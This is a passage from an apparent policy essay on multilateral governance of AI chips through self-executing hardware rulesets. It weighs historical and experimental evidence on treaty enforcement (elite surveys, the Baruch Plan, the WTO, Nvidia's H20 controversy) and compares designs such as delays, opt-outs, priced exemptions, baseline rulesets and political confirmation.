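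Commercial interests could favour joining. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that manufacturers would rather follow one multilateral standard than several national ones, and that chips with tamper-resistant controls could be sold in more markets. The argument is more convincing for chips that only verify how they are used. Customers may hesitate to buy a chip whose rules foreign governments can tighten later, and producers that expect this have a reason to prefer verification.

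In the table, the importer appears fairly willing to accept self-execution, but mainly because a treaty is even worse for it. At *q* = 0.5, the treaty is worth −1.67 and self-execution 0.67. The importer may also be unable to stay out. If the producers put guarantee processors into every advanced chip they sell, the ruleset will apply to the importer's new chips whether or not its government joins. Joining would then only affect whether it has some say over the rules, and a share in a collective key could be worth having even if it rarely decides a vote.

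Verification would leave the importer more freedom. Under Aarne and Petrie's version, a chip's owner can always decline to provide evidence, and the chip keeps working. The other parties might respond by restricting trade or refusing to sell the importer chips, which could hurt a small state badly, but its hospitals and banks would not stop working when a ruleset expired. The importer is the least concerned about a rival's secret escape, since it is not in the race. But it would suffer as much as anyone from a catastrophic collapse, and it has almost no power to prevent one.

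## Evidence on whether stronger enforcement attracts or deters states

Governments have never had to choose between an ordinary treaty on AI chips and a self-executing arrangement, so there is no direct evidence of which they prefer. The closest evidence comes from a survey of officials, laboratory research with students, the membership of environmental treaties, and two attempts to stop states from vetoing enforcement. China and the chipmaker Nvidia have also reacted to proposals for controls inside chips, but a single state would have held those controls.

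### Promises that officials expect to break

Downs and colleagues argued that a government that doubts it will comply with a treaty will avoid treaties that punish noncompliance. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, in *No False Promises* (2017), tested this on 95 members of the American policy elite, who averaged 22 years of relevant experience and included former members of Congress, trade negotiators and business executives.

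Each participant read about a trade agreement that would benefit its members more if other countries also joined and complied. Some participants, chosen at random, read that an independent mechanism would promptly punish any rule-breaking country by taking away some of the agreement's benefits. The others read that the agreement had no formal punishment. All participants estimated how likely they were to sign, on a five-step scale with steps of 20 percentage points. They then learned that their own country had a 50% chance of being unable to meet its obligations, and answered again.

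The table shows both sets of answers as reported in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2015), an earlier working paper on the same survey.

| Stated chance of signing | Share of participants before the warning | Share of participants after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5% | 13% |
| 21–40% | 3% | 23% |
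| 41–60% | 27% | 26% |
| 61–80% | 47% | 28% |
| 81–100% | 17% | 9% |

The share of participants who put their chance of signing above 60% fell from 64% before the warning to 37% after it. The average answer fell by 0.74 of a step, or about 15 percentage points. The fall was 3 points larger when the treaty had a punishment clause, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that officials dislike making promises their country may break, whether or not the treaty punishes violations.

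The researchers suspect that officials fear a damaged reputation or informal retaliation. Such harm takes years to develop, so it should worry patient people more. The more patient participants did react more strongly to the warning. The researchers measured patience by offering 20 choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger prize within 60 days. A large difference in patience was associated with an extra fall of about 11 points. This is only a correlation, because the researchers could not assign patience at random.

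The finding about punishment is less certain than the published conclusion suggests. In the working paper's simplest estimate, the clause lowered willingness to sign after the warning by 0.19 of a step, with a standard error of 0.22. The 95% interval runs from the clause deepening the fall by about 12 points to reducing it by 5. An extra fall of 12 points would be almost as large as the effect of the warning itself. The researchers also reminded every participant that default could damage the country's credibility, which may have reduced the additional effect of formal punishment.

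People seem to favor enforcement when nobody has raised the risk of default. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014), found that an enforcement mechanism made 509 university students more willing to ratify a trade agreement, and reported similar patterns among 92 American policy elites. This fits the idea that enforcement reassures members because it also binds the others.

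Both studies concern a penalty for default, whereas governed chips would make default impossible as long as they worked. That difference could change the officials' answers in either direction. An official who fears making a false promise might welcome the chips, because the country would keep its word even after a change of government. But the events that would have caused a default could still happen, and the country could no longer limit its losses by refusing to comply. The survey did not tell participants how harmful compliance would be, and it described a country that was unable to comply rather than one that refused.

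The researchers considered including self-execution in the survey. They first showed three versions of the punishment clause to several people directly involved in American trade decisions. These reviewers judged the version with automatic enforcement implausible in any foreseeable trade law, so the researchers left it out. The reviewers were judging whether such a system could exist, which gives little indication of whether they would have wanted one. Officials from a country weaker than the United States might also have answered differently.

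### Players who could bind themselves

Experimenters can easily bind people automatically in a laboratory. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) put participants in Amsterdam into groups of four and gave each player 20 points per round. In one version of the game, each point a player put into a common fund gave every member of the group 0.4 points. The group received 1.6 points in total, but the contributor lost 0.6, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

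Before contributing, the players could form an organisation. Each first announced whether they wanted to join. Those who did then voted, and the organisation formed only if they all agreed. If it formed, the game automatically moved all 20 of each member's points into the fund, and the members shared a fee of 2 points. Players who stayed out could still choose how much to contribute, if anything.

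With no organisation and no contributions, each player earned 20 points. If three players bound themselves and the fourth contributed nothing, the three earned 23.3 each and the fourth earned 44. If all four did so, each earned 31.5. Three selfish players should have gone ahead without the fourth, since 23.3 is better than 20.

Players usually refused to form an organisation that left one of them out. When three players wanted an organisation, they formed it only 23% of the time, compared with 69% when all four wanted one. The figure for four players rose to 86% in the second half of the game, as players learned. Of the 95 organisations that formed, 79 included all four players. Most organisations also included everyone in a second version of the game, which paid 0.65 points per point contributed. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unfairness, because the members'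 contributions would have benefited an outsider who earned nearly twice as much as they did.

The option to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points. Without it, contributions fell from 12.4 in the first round to 0.7 in the last.

Kosfeld and colleagues also ran a version in which members could choose their contributions but faced a certain punishment for giving less than everything. Players learned more slowly, but otherwise the results did not differ significantly. This is the closest available comparison between binding people and punishing them, and it suggests the choice of method matters little. However, the punishment was so certain and so large that members could never gain by breaking the rule. Treaties seldom impose such penalties, and the survey of officials described a weaker one.

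The players also knew exactly what they were agreeing to. The rule never changed, compliance was never more harmful in one round than in another, and no majority could impose a new obligation on a member. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people will bind themselves to a known rule when everyone else does the same. It did not test whether people would accept rules that others may write later, as a bloc does when it joins a self-executing arrangement. It also raises a doubt about partial membership, because if the blocs behaved like the students, A, B, C and D might refuse to govern their chips as long as E stayed out, even if the four would gain by going ahead.

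### Environmental treaties and their members

Governments have decided thousands of times whether to ratify environmental treaties, which differ in how much they demand. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) compared more than 200 of these treaties that were open to countries worldwide. Treaties with specific obligations, such as numerical targets, had fewer members, as they expected. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect, although they had expected these to keep countries away too. Treaties that offered financial or technical assistance had considerably more members, and procedures for settling disputes also tended to raise membership.

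A later study of closely related data was less encouraging. *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification* (Spilker and Koubi, 2016) found that countries were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties than "soft" ones. It classified treaties by their targets, their monitoring and enforcement, and their procedures for settling disputes, and used yearly ratification records for about 160 countries and 220 treaties from 1950 to 2000.

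The two results do not necessarily conflict. Spilker and Koubi combined in one measure features that Bernauer and colleagues had examined separately, so their result cannot show which feature deterred countries. If precise targets deter countries on their own, the measure could show a deterrent effect even if enforcement adds nothing.

A self-executing decision on chips could not separate these features either, because it always contains the kind of specific obligation that seems to deter members. Bernauer and colleagues mention one possible way to reduce the problem. In a formal model by Gilligan, demanding rules reduce membership only if every member must adopt the same level. The blocs could set a separate limit for each member, though they would then have to bargain over five limits.

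Spilker and Koubi also found that countries ratify treaties less often when their constitution requires a legislative supermajority to approve them. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, so the founding agreement on AI chips could fail there even if the president wanted to join.

These comparisons include only treaties that governments negotiated. Bernauer and colleagues accept that some of the hardest problems may never lead to a treaty. If states had refused to discuss strict enforcement of an important rule, the refusal would not appear in either study. Enforcement in environmental treaties is also usually mild, often limited to reports, a compliance committee and perhaps the loss of some privileges. That it has not deterred states from joining is poor evidence of how they would respond to a device that can stop a data centre.

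### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet veto

In 1946 the great powers discussed a much stronger form of enforcement. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the new United Nations had created a commission of twelve states to find a way to control the technology. American advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would own or control uranium mines and run all dangerous plants. It would distribute the plants among many countries. If a state seized the plants on its territory, other states would have time to respond before it could build a bomb. Aarne and Petrie make a similar argument for rulesets.

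Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan on 14 June 1946, added penalties for violations to it. He wanted them to be as immediate and certain as possible, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs in stages, after the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, so enforcement would depend on states' compliance, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. Later that year Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov accepted that the veto would not apply to inspectors' daily work, but the Soviet government still refused to give up its veto over punishment. On 30 December the commission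 approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposal then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never took effect.

That vote shows why the Soviet government valued its veto. It had one reliable supporter among the eleven other members, so without the veto it would have been in E's position on nearly every question. Acheson thought the punishment clause was a mistake because he expected Moscow to see it as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance against the Soviet Union. He also thought punishing a great power would mean war, whatever the voting rule.

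But the Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse. It would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still held bombs. The American navy tested two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations. Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945. Its first reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the commission voted, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The Soviet government was so committed to having its own weapons that it would probably have rejected the plan even if it had kept its veto.

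Nearly all states later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which has much weaker enforcement. Serious violations may go to the Security Council, where the five permanent members can veto any punishment. Weaker enforcement may help explain why more states accepted this treaty, but it also let those five states keep their nuclear weapons, so it required much less of the Soviet Union than Baruch's plan would have.

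Self-execution would answer one of Acheson's objections, because the blocs could apply a limit to a great power's chips without going to war. But it would, if anything, strengthen the Soviet objection to being governed by a hostile majority, because an outvoted great power could no longer rely on the others' reluctance to fight.

### Automatic rulings at the World Trade Organization

Half a century later, trading states did give up a veto over enforcement, when the WTO made panel rulings almost automatic in 1995. The United States wanted this change because other governments could block rulings in its favour. Many of its trading partners accepted it partly because they hoped shared enforcement would restrain the United States, the strongest member, which had been imposing trade penalties on its own judgement under a domestic law, Section 301.

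American politicians still worried about losing control. To win Senate votes in November 1994, President Clinton agreed with Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, on a commission of American judges that would review WTO rulings against the United States. If the commission found three rulings unreasonable within five years, Congress could vote on leaving the WTO. Congress never created the commission, but the agreement helped senators accept automatic rulings by giving them a possible way to leave.

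The new system did not keep states away. By the end of 1994, 128 governments had signed the GATT, and by August 2024 the WTO had 166 members. China joined in 2001 and Russia in 2012, so two great powers accepted rulings that they could not block. But states probably join mainly for better access to foreign markets. Comoros and Timor-Leste joined in August 2024, more than four years after the appeals system stopped working. The growth in membership therefore shows that states will tolerate enforcement when membership is valuable enough, but not that enforcement attracted them.

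The United States, the strongest member, later turned against the WTO's dispute system. It had opposed the reappointment of individual appeal judges in 2011 and 2016, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case, and it has been unable to take new cases since December 2019. The last judge's term ended in November 2020. A proposal to start filling the vacancies eventually won the backing of 130 members, but the United States had rejected it more than 80 times by the middle of 2025.

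Panels still hear disputes, but a government that loses can appeal to a body that has no judges, which leaves the ruling unresolved. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. Since 2020 some members have used a substitute appeals procedure among themselves. The group now includes the European Union, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

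The United States regained the power to refuse rulings without leaving the WTO by vetoing the appointment of judges. The veto was enough because rulings stop becoming final when nobody appoints judges, so the default outcome favours the state that wants less enforcement. If governed chips lock down on expiry, vetoing appointments would not free a bloc's own chips from the rules. Strong states that have learned from the WTO might therefore look much more closely at the default outcome before joining.

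The United States also complained about particular rulings, especially those that restricted its duties on imports sold below their normal price. Governments could not have predicted all of these rulings in 1994. So a state's willingness to join is a poor guide to whether it will still accept enforcement after 20 years in which it has lost some cases.

### Alleged backdoors in Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, and the United States had agreed weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature.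 It asked Nvidia for documents about possible "backdoors", hidden ways for outsiders to access a chip.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued against ever building in a backdoor or a kill switch, a function that lets someone disable a chip remotely. He wrote that it would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of 1993 that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed.

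The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, but in August Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they reportedly told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Security may have been only part of the reason, since China also wanted to build up its own chip industry and was negotiating with the United States over trade. Its reaction still fits the expectation that a state will look for other suppliers when it suspects a rival can control its chips.

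The Chip Security Act, the American proposal that had helped cause the alarm, was much milder than a ruleset. Members of both houses of Congress introduced it in May 2025. The bill would require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of enactment and require exporters to report diverted chips. It would also direct the government to study further security mechanisms, but would not itself require a kill switch. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

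In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that can help data-centre operators monitor their chips, including where they are. Customers decide whether to install it, and Nvidia said the software could not disable a chip. This suggests that a manufacturer may cooperate with verification while opposing enforcement, a distinction that Aarne and Petrie draw. Because the software is voluntary, its release doesn't show whether Nvidia would accept mandatory verification.

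### One controller or several

China complained that the United States might control chips in Chinese data centres. A shared system would partly address this by giving China a key and, under a unanimity rule, a veto. Nvidia's objection, made by Reber, applies to any mechanism that lets someone outside the data centre disable a chip, whoever holds the keys. Requiring several signatures would make a stolen key less dangerous, but a flaw in the firmware could still let an attacker bypass the signature check.

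Most of the recent evidence therefore concerns control by one state and does not show whether China would welcome or reject shared control. No government has publicly offered China a key, and even if one did, China might still suspect an American firm of hiding a flaw in the hardware.

In 1946 the Soviet Union faced control by an international authority, which it distrusted because the United States and its friends had most of the votes. At the WTO the United States distrusted judges whom it had helped appoint along with the other members. Both cases suggest that a great power may not be satisfied with shared control if the others can overrule it. But the Soviet Union also had strong reasons to want its own bomb, and the United States accepted the WTO's rulings for more than two decades before it disabled the appeals system. Two cases with such different outcomes cannot show how often great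 powers would accept shared control of chips.

A survey could test this more directly. Researchers could repeat the study by Hafner-Burton and colleagues with officials from several countries, varying the form of enforcement and who controls it. Some participants would read about a treaty with penalties, others about chips under American control, and others about chips that needed signatures from several governments. Automatic enforcement would seem less implausible than it did to the trade specialists, because the officials could read engineering designs for it. Their answers would be hypothetical, but researchers could use them to separate two kinds of distrust, which they cannot do with the reactions of 2025.

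Diplomacy has not yet tested whether stronger enforcement attracts or deters states. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement a day later used a plainer name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). An incident channel lets each government warn the other when something goes wrong, but it gives neither a say over the other's chips, and each remains free to decide how to respond to a warning.

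## Designs that give back some discretion

The five blocs might want governed chips without leaving every decision to the hardware. Each of five designs would give E back part of what it could otherwise get by not complying, such as time, a limit on its losses or a way to show how strongly it objects. In all of them, a new ruleset still needs four of the five signatures, and E has voted against lowering the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. Nobody has built any of these designs, so the evidence comes from engineering studies, models of trade agreements and the rules of the World Health Organization (WHO).

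### A delay before the limit starts

The blocs could write a start date into the file they sign. For example, A, B, C and D sign a file on 1 February that sets a limit of 10^25 FLOP until 31 July and 10^24 from 1 August. E's operators have to install it by 31 March, when their old ruleset expires. Each chip then uses its clock to switch to the lower limit on 1 August, without further action by anyone.

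E gains six months in which its ministers can prepare voters for the change and its diplomats can seek three other signatures on an update that cancels it. But E cannot extend the delay to two years, as it might under a treaty. The other blocs know the exact day the limit will start, so they lose almost no assurance about the future.

They do give up restraint during the delay. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (roughly 40% of its rated speed), would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, so E could complete six such runs before August. Developers in the other blocs could do the same, and a date announced in advance gives all of them a reason to hurry. The blocs could reduce this rush by granting the delay only to runs already under way on the day of the vote.

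A delay also helps catch mistakes. Until August, the chips could report which jobs the new limit would have stopped, without stopping them. If those jobs included weather forecasts, the blocs would have time to sign a correction.

Governments have changed their minds about how long such a delay should be. The WHO's International Health Regulations, to which nearly every country is a party, set rules for detecting and responding to outbreaks. In 2022 the WHO's members cut the time between formal notice of an amendment and its entry into force from 24 months to 12, and the time for rejecting an amendment from 18 months to 10. Seven countries, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, then rejected the next set of amendments because their parliaments had not yet approved them. They intend to withdraw these rejections after their parliaments vote, which suggests that the new timetable was too short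 for some legislatures.

### A right to opt out

The health regulations let a government refuse an amendment, but only within a fixed period. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, contrasts this with the WHO's new Pandemic Agreement, which states must ratify before it can enter into force. A government that does nothing therefore accepts an amendment to the regulations but stays outside the agreement. A ministerial answer published by the UK Parliament describes ten months of domestic review for the 2024 amendments, ending on 19 July 2025.

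The United States rejected those amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. In a joint statement, the secretaries of health and state objected that the amendments used vague terms, gave the WHO undue influence over American policy and threatened national sovereignty. They also noted that the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO. E would be in a similar position, because withdrawing would not free its chips.

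The United States had started the revision itself with a package of proposals in January 2022, and the members adopted the result by consensus in June 2024, so the country had not been outvoted. A new American administration then took a different view. The opt-out therefore served a country in D's position, which votes for a limit and later regrets it, as well as it would serve one in E's position.

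A chip-based system could give each bloc 60 days after a vote to sign an opt-out with its own key. If E opted out, its chips would accept the notice and keep the old limit of 10^25, and the other blocs' chips would ignore the notice. Each chip would need a way to determine which bloc it belongs to. Petrie and colleagues describe how a chip could estimate its location from the time a message takes to reach a trusted landmark. This method typically identifies little more than the country, which would be precise enough here, but a company from A could still rent a data centre in E and train above the new limit there.

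An opt-out gives E back its full power to refuse. E can limit its losses, object openly and remain a member. The other blocs lose more assurance than under any other design, because E may train at 10^25 while they are limited to 10^24. If E waited until the last day, as the United States did, the other blocs would have no time to respond. The agreement could give them another two weeks to opt out too, but then one refusal might lead to four more and leave the vote without effect.

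Only eleven of the 196 parties to the health regulations rejected the 2024 amendments, and seven did so provisionally. This is weak evidence that opt-outs on chips would be rare, because a country gains no military advantage over its neighbours by rejecting a common format for health documents. Governments also carry out the regulations themselves, so one that dislikes an amendment can accept it and then carry it out badly.

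According to Aarne and Petrie, owners who could permanently decline any update would install only those that gave them more freedom, so the rules could never become stricter. They could also decline repairs to faulty firmware. An opt-out should therefore apply only to the new limit, and E's chips should still have to install security fixes. Engineers would then have to maintain and test two versions of the rules for as long as E stayed out.

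### A temporary exemption at a price

Almost all trade agreements contain an escape clause, a compromise between obeying and opting out that lets a country temporarily suspend a promise without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, use a mathematical model to explain why governments want such clauses and why using them must carry a penalty.

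In the model, two countries have promised each other low tariffs. In each period, firms press their government for protection, and nobody can predict how hard they will press in future. *B* is what a government would gain in one period by raising its tariffs while the other country keeps its promise. Without an escape clause, one breach ends cooperation for good. The agreement can then survive every possible shock only if

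δ > *B*max / (*P* − *N* + *B*max)

Here *B*max is the largest gain from cheating that any shock could produce. *P* and *N* are the average values of a period with and without cooperation, and δ is what a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth today. Suppose cooperation adds 2 per period. If the gain from cheating never exceeds 8, δ must be above 0.8. If a rare shock could raise that gain to 18, δ must be above 0.9, even if the shock may be decades away.

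An escape clause with a price *k* removes this dependence on the worst case. A government keeps its promise while *B* is below *k*. When *B* is higher, it pays *k*, raises its tariffs for one period and then cooperates again. The other country tolerates this because it may need the clause itself one day. Governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little if the price is too low, while a government under severe pressure leaves for good if the price is too high. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical countries would agree on a price between these extremes. A government pays voluntarily and in public to protect its reputation, so the international institution only has to tell the other countries that the government has paid.

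Rosendorff (2005), in *Stability and Rigidity*, finds a similar trade-off in the WTO's dispute settlement procedure. The procedure gives states more opportunities to suspend their obligations when domestic pressure rises unexpectedly, which reduces cooperation in each period but makes the whole system less likely to collapse. The United States disabled the WTO's appeals system anyway, which shows that such flexibility does not always satisfy a powerful member.

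Rosendorff and Milner also reply to Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over agreements they expect to last. If a state can suspend an obligation later, the obligation's original terms matter less. Since no state knows who will need the escape clause most, each has less reason to fight over it at the start. A priced exemption could therefore make the founding agreement easier for the five blocs to reach.

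A bloc could give up computing time rather than money in exchange for a training run, because a chip can measure computing time but cannot observe a bank transfer. Under the GATT, a country that raised one trade barrier was supposed to lower another. Similarly, E's chips might block all training for two months and then allow a single run of up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. E would give up the computing time before the run, which would also give the other blocs two months' warning.

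The loss model used earlier shows how much the price matters. In that model, each state loses 2, 6 or 20 from a decision, with equal probability, loses 15 if it leaves, and gains 10 from its rivals' restraint. The table assumes that all states are alike and that nobody benefits from the price a state pays.

| Price of an exemption | Decisions each state carries out | What it does about the others | Average loss | Value of joining |
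|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 3 | Pays | 4 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 2 in 3 | Pays | 6 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 2 in 3 | Leaves | 7.67 | −1 |

At a price of 16, nobody buys an exemption, so the result is the same as for self-execution without exemptions. At a price of 10, states carry out as many decisions as at 16, because a state that buys an exemption would otherwise have left. Each state loses less, and joining becomes worthwhile. At a price of 5, states also buy exemptions from the middling decision, and the arrangement is worth no more than an ordinary treaty.

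The historical evidence for the theory is suggestive. Under the GATT, a country that used the escape clause had to compensate exporters or accept retaliation, and members used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the less demanding rules against "dumping", which is selling abroad at an unfairly low price, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. Europe's system of linked exchange rates shows what can happen when escape becomes too difficult. Over time it allowed less adjustment of currency values, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992. Rosendorff and Milner offer these cases as illustrations and leave systematic tests to later research.

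### Weeks are enough for a forbidden run

According to Rosendorff and Milner, several arms control treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice, but no arms control treaty seems to allow a temporary suspension. They suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control than in trade, because the public and interest groups are less involved.

Another possible reason, which matters more for chips, is that some suspensions have lasting effects. Most of the damage from suspending a tariff promise for a year ends with the year, but a country that suspends a limit on missiles still has the extra missiles afterwards. A trained model also remains after an exemption ends. On the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, a one-month exemption is long enough to train at 10^25 FLOP, and a run of 3 × 10^24 takes only about nine days. E could use the exemption to train a model that the rule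 forbids, and then keep it.

The blocs could reduce this danger by limiting the exemption to one named run and a fixed number of operations. Petrie and colleagues describe operating licences that could do this. The licence should expire automatically, because a chip's owner could block a later shutdown message. The rules could also keep a large model permanently on governed chips and let it run only with particular safeguards. If running the model also required a licence that four blocs renewed regularly, they could shut it down later by not renewing it. They could not undo what E's researchers had learned, or the damage if the model had already helped in an attack or escaped control.

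Several blocs may also want exemptions at the same time. A new training method that works only above 10^24 FLOP would tempt A as much as E. Rosendorff and Milner say that simultaneous shocks would not change their main result for trade. But for AI, five exemptions in the same month would restart the race the limit was meant to prevent.

### What quiet noncompliance does better

In the trade model, the escape clause works because a government that uses it accepts a penalty in public. E's ministers may prefer to delay quietly under a treaty, so that they can tell voters and the other blocs different things. An exemption in the firmware makes that much harder because it leaves a record of when E used it and for how large a run.

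Governments in the GATT often preferred "voluntary" export limits, like the one on Japanese steel, to the escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner attribute this to the limits' lower cost, but the limits also let governments avoid formally invoking the clause. E would have no such alternative on its governed chips.

A formal exemption also needs criteria, set in advance, for who qualifies. The postwar Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates allowed a country to devalue its currency in a "fundamental disequilibrium". Economists could not agree on what this meant, so governments could argue that they qualified. A chip, however, needs a condition it can test. If the condition were a national emergency, somebody would have to certify it. E would certify its own emergencies too easily, and if the other four had to sign, the exemption would depend on their consent.

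Requiring a bloc to give up training time in exchange for an exemption avoids this problem, since any bloc that does so can have the exemption. It also discourages E from exaggerating its troubles. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies the same difficulty in trade, where only a government itself knows how much political pressure it is under. But although this requirement formally treats blocs equally, it doesn't in practice, because a bloc with many spare chips can give up two months of training more easily than a bloc with few.

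Informal leniency also sets less of a precedent than a formal exemption. If D overlooks E's slow inspections, it can later deny that it agreed to them, but if it signs an exemption, the other blocs may ask for the same. A general exemption written into the code covers any bloc that meets its conditions, including ones the negotiators never had in mind.

### A baseline that keeps ordinary uses running

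With a baseline ruleset, E could let its old ruleset expire on 31 March without installing the new one. Its chips would then fall back on a permanent set of permitted uses instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take these uses away.

Petrie and colleagues propose letting chips run anything in a cluster so small that criminals could obtain as much computing power elsewhere. Chips could also run permanently approved jobs, such as a common scientific simulation or a tested model that answers questions. To apply the rule on small clusters, a chip would have to confirm how many other chips it is connected to and how much data can leave the cluster.

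E could then refuse a ruleset while its hospitals and banks kept working. The other blocs would lose very little assurance, because the baseline permits less training than the ruleset E refused. Suppose E loses 10 by falling back and 15 by leaving. E's worst loss is then the same as with an exemption priced at 10, but with the fallback E trains nothing above the limit.

For the same reason, the baseline does not help E with the vote it has just lost. E wants to train models with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and its chips would block that under either set of rules. The baseline protects E from other dangers, such as a ruleset that slows down only the type of chip E uses, or a threat to let all the chips lock down. Aarne and Petrie think the baseline would make voting without a veto easier to accept, but they still expect major states to reject an arrangement that could keep them out of frontier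 research indefinitely.

They also think a baseline would be very hard to build into the first generation of governed chips. An owner who relies on it has declined an update, so nobody could reliably make that owner install a correction, and a loophole might last as long as the chip. For example, an owner might train several small models on separate clusters and combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, which limits the danger but does not remove it. Training methods also improve, so a cluster that is harmless today might be able to produce a dangerous model in a few years.

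Permanent approvals are also risky because people may not discover what a model can do until long after its release. If E could approve jobs alone, it could use approvals to get around the limit, so each approval should need four signatures, as a ruleset does.

The blocs might prefer to write restrictions on future rulesets into the firmware, such as a ban on rules that single out one state. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could express such a ban precisely enough for a program to test.

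### A last political decision before the keys are used

The simplest design leaves the chip unchanged. After the vote, the governments of A, B, C and D have 30 days to confirm the decision, and their keyholders sign only once all four have confirmed. Until then, the chips keep the old ruleset, which must remain valid for at least that long. E does not have to confirm, because requiring all five confirmations would turn the four-of-five rule into unanimity.

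This mainly helps a bloc that has second thoughts. If D elects a new government within the 30 days, that government can still refuse. It would also have suited the seven countries that rejected the health amendments while they waited for their parliaments, since their stated reason was procedural. E benefits only indirectly, by gaining another month to win over one of the four.

The 30-day pause therefore makes the decision less certain until the keyholders sign. If each of the four has an independent 95% chance of confirming, all four confirm only 81% of the time. Each can also use the pause to demand a further concession. After the signing, the other blocs have as much assurance as they would have had without the pause.

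Confirmation can catch mistakes if engineers first run the finished file on test chips and ministers then approve the file itself, not just a summary. The blockchain failures showed that a summary may differ from the file. The chip cannot check whether a government has confirmed the file, so a keyholder could still sign too early. A bloc could prevent this by splitting its key between two offices so that neither can sign alone.

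### The designs compared

The opt-out and the exemption protect E best against this particular limit because they let E train above it, but for the same reason they weaken the other blocs' assurance most. The delay, the baseline and the confirmation keep the limit intact once it is in force. The blocs could combine these three, although the baseline would probably have to wait for a later generation of chips. The entries in the table are judgements, not measurements.

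| Design | Speed | Assurance for the other blocs | Protection of E | Visibility | Exposure to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added discretion | Within one update lifetime | High | Low | High | High |
| Delay | Slower by a fixed time | High after the start date, low before it | Time to adjust, but no way to refuse | High | Lower, if the blocs test during the delay |
| Opt-out | Slower by the length of the window | Low | High | High | Lower for a bloc that opts out, but two versions to maintain |
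| Paid exemption | Unchanged for blocs that do not use it | Medium at a well-chosen price, low if one run can do lasting harm | Medium to high, depending on the price | High, with a record of each use | Medium, since the conditions may contain loopholes |
| Baseline ruleset | Unchanged | High | High against lockdown and abusive rules, low against this limit | High, if chips report which rules they run | Lower for ordinary uses, but flaws in the baseline may be permanent |
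| Political confirmation | Slower by about a month | Lower before signing, high afterwards | Low for E, higher for a bloc that changes its mind | Medium, since talks may be private | Lower, if ministers approve the tested file |
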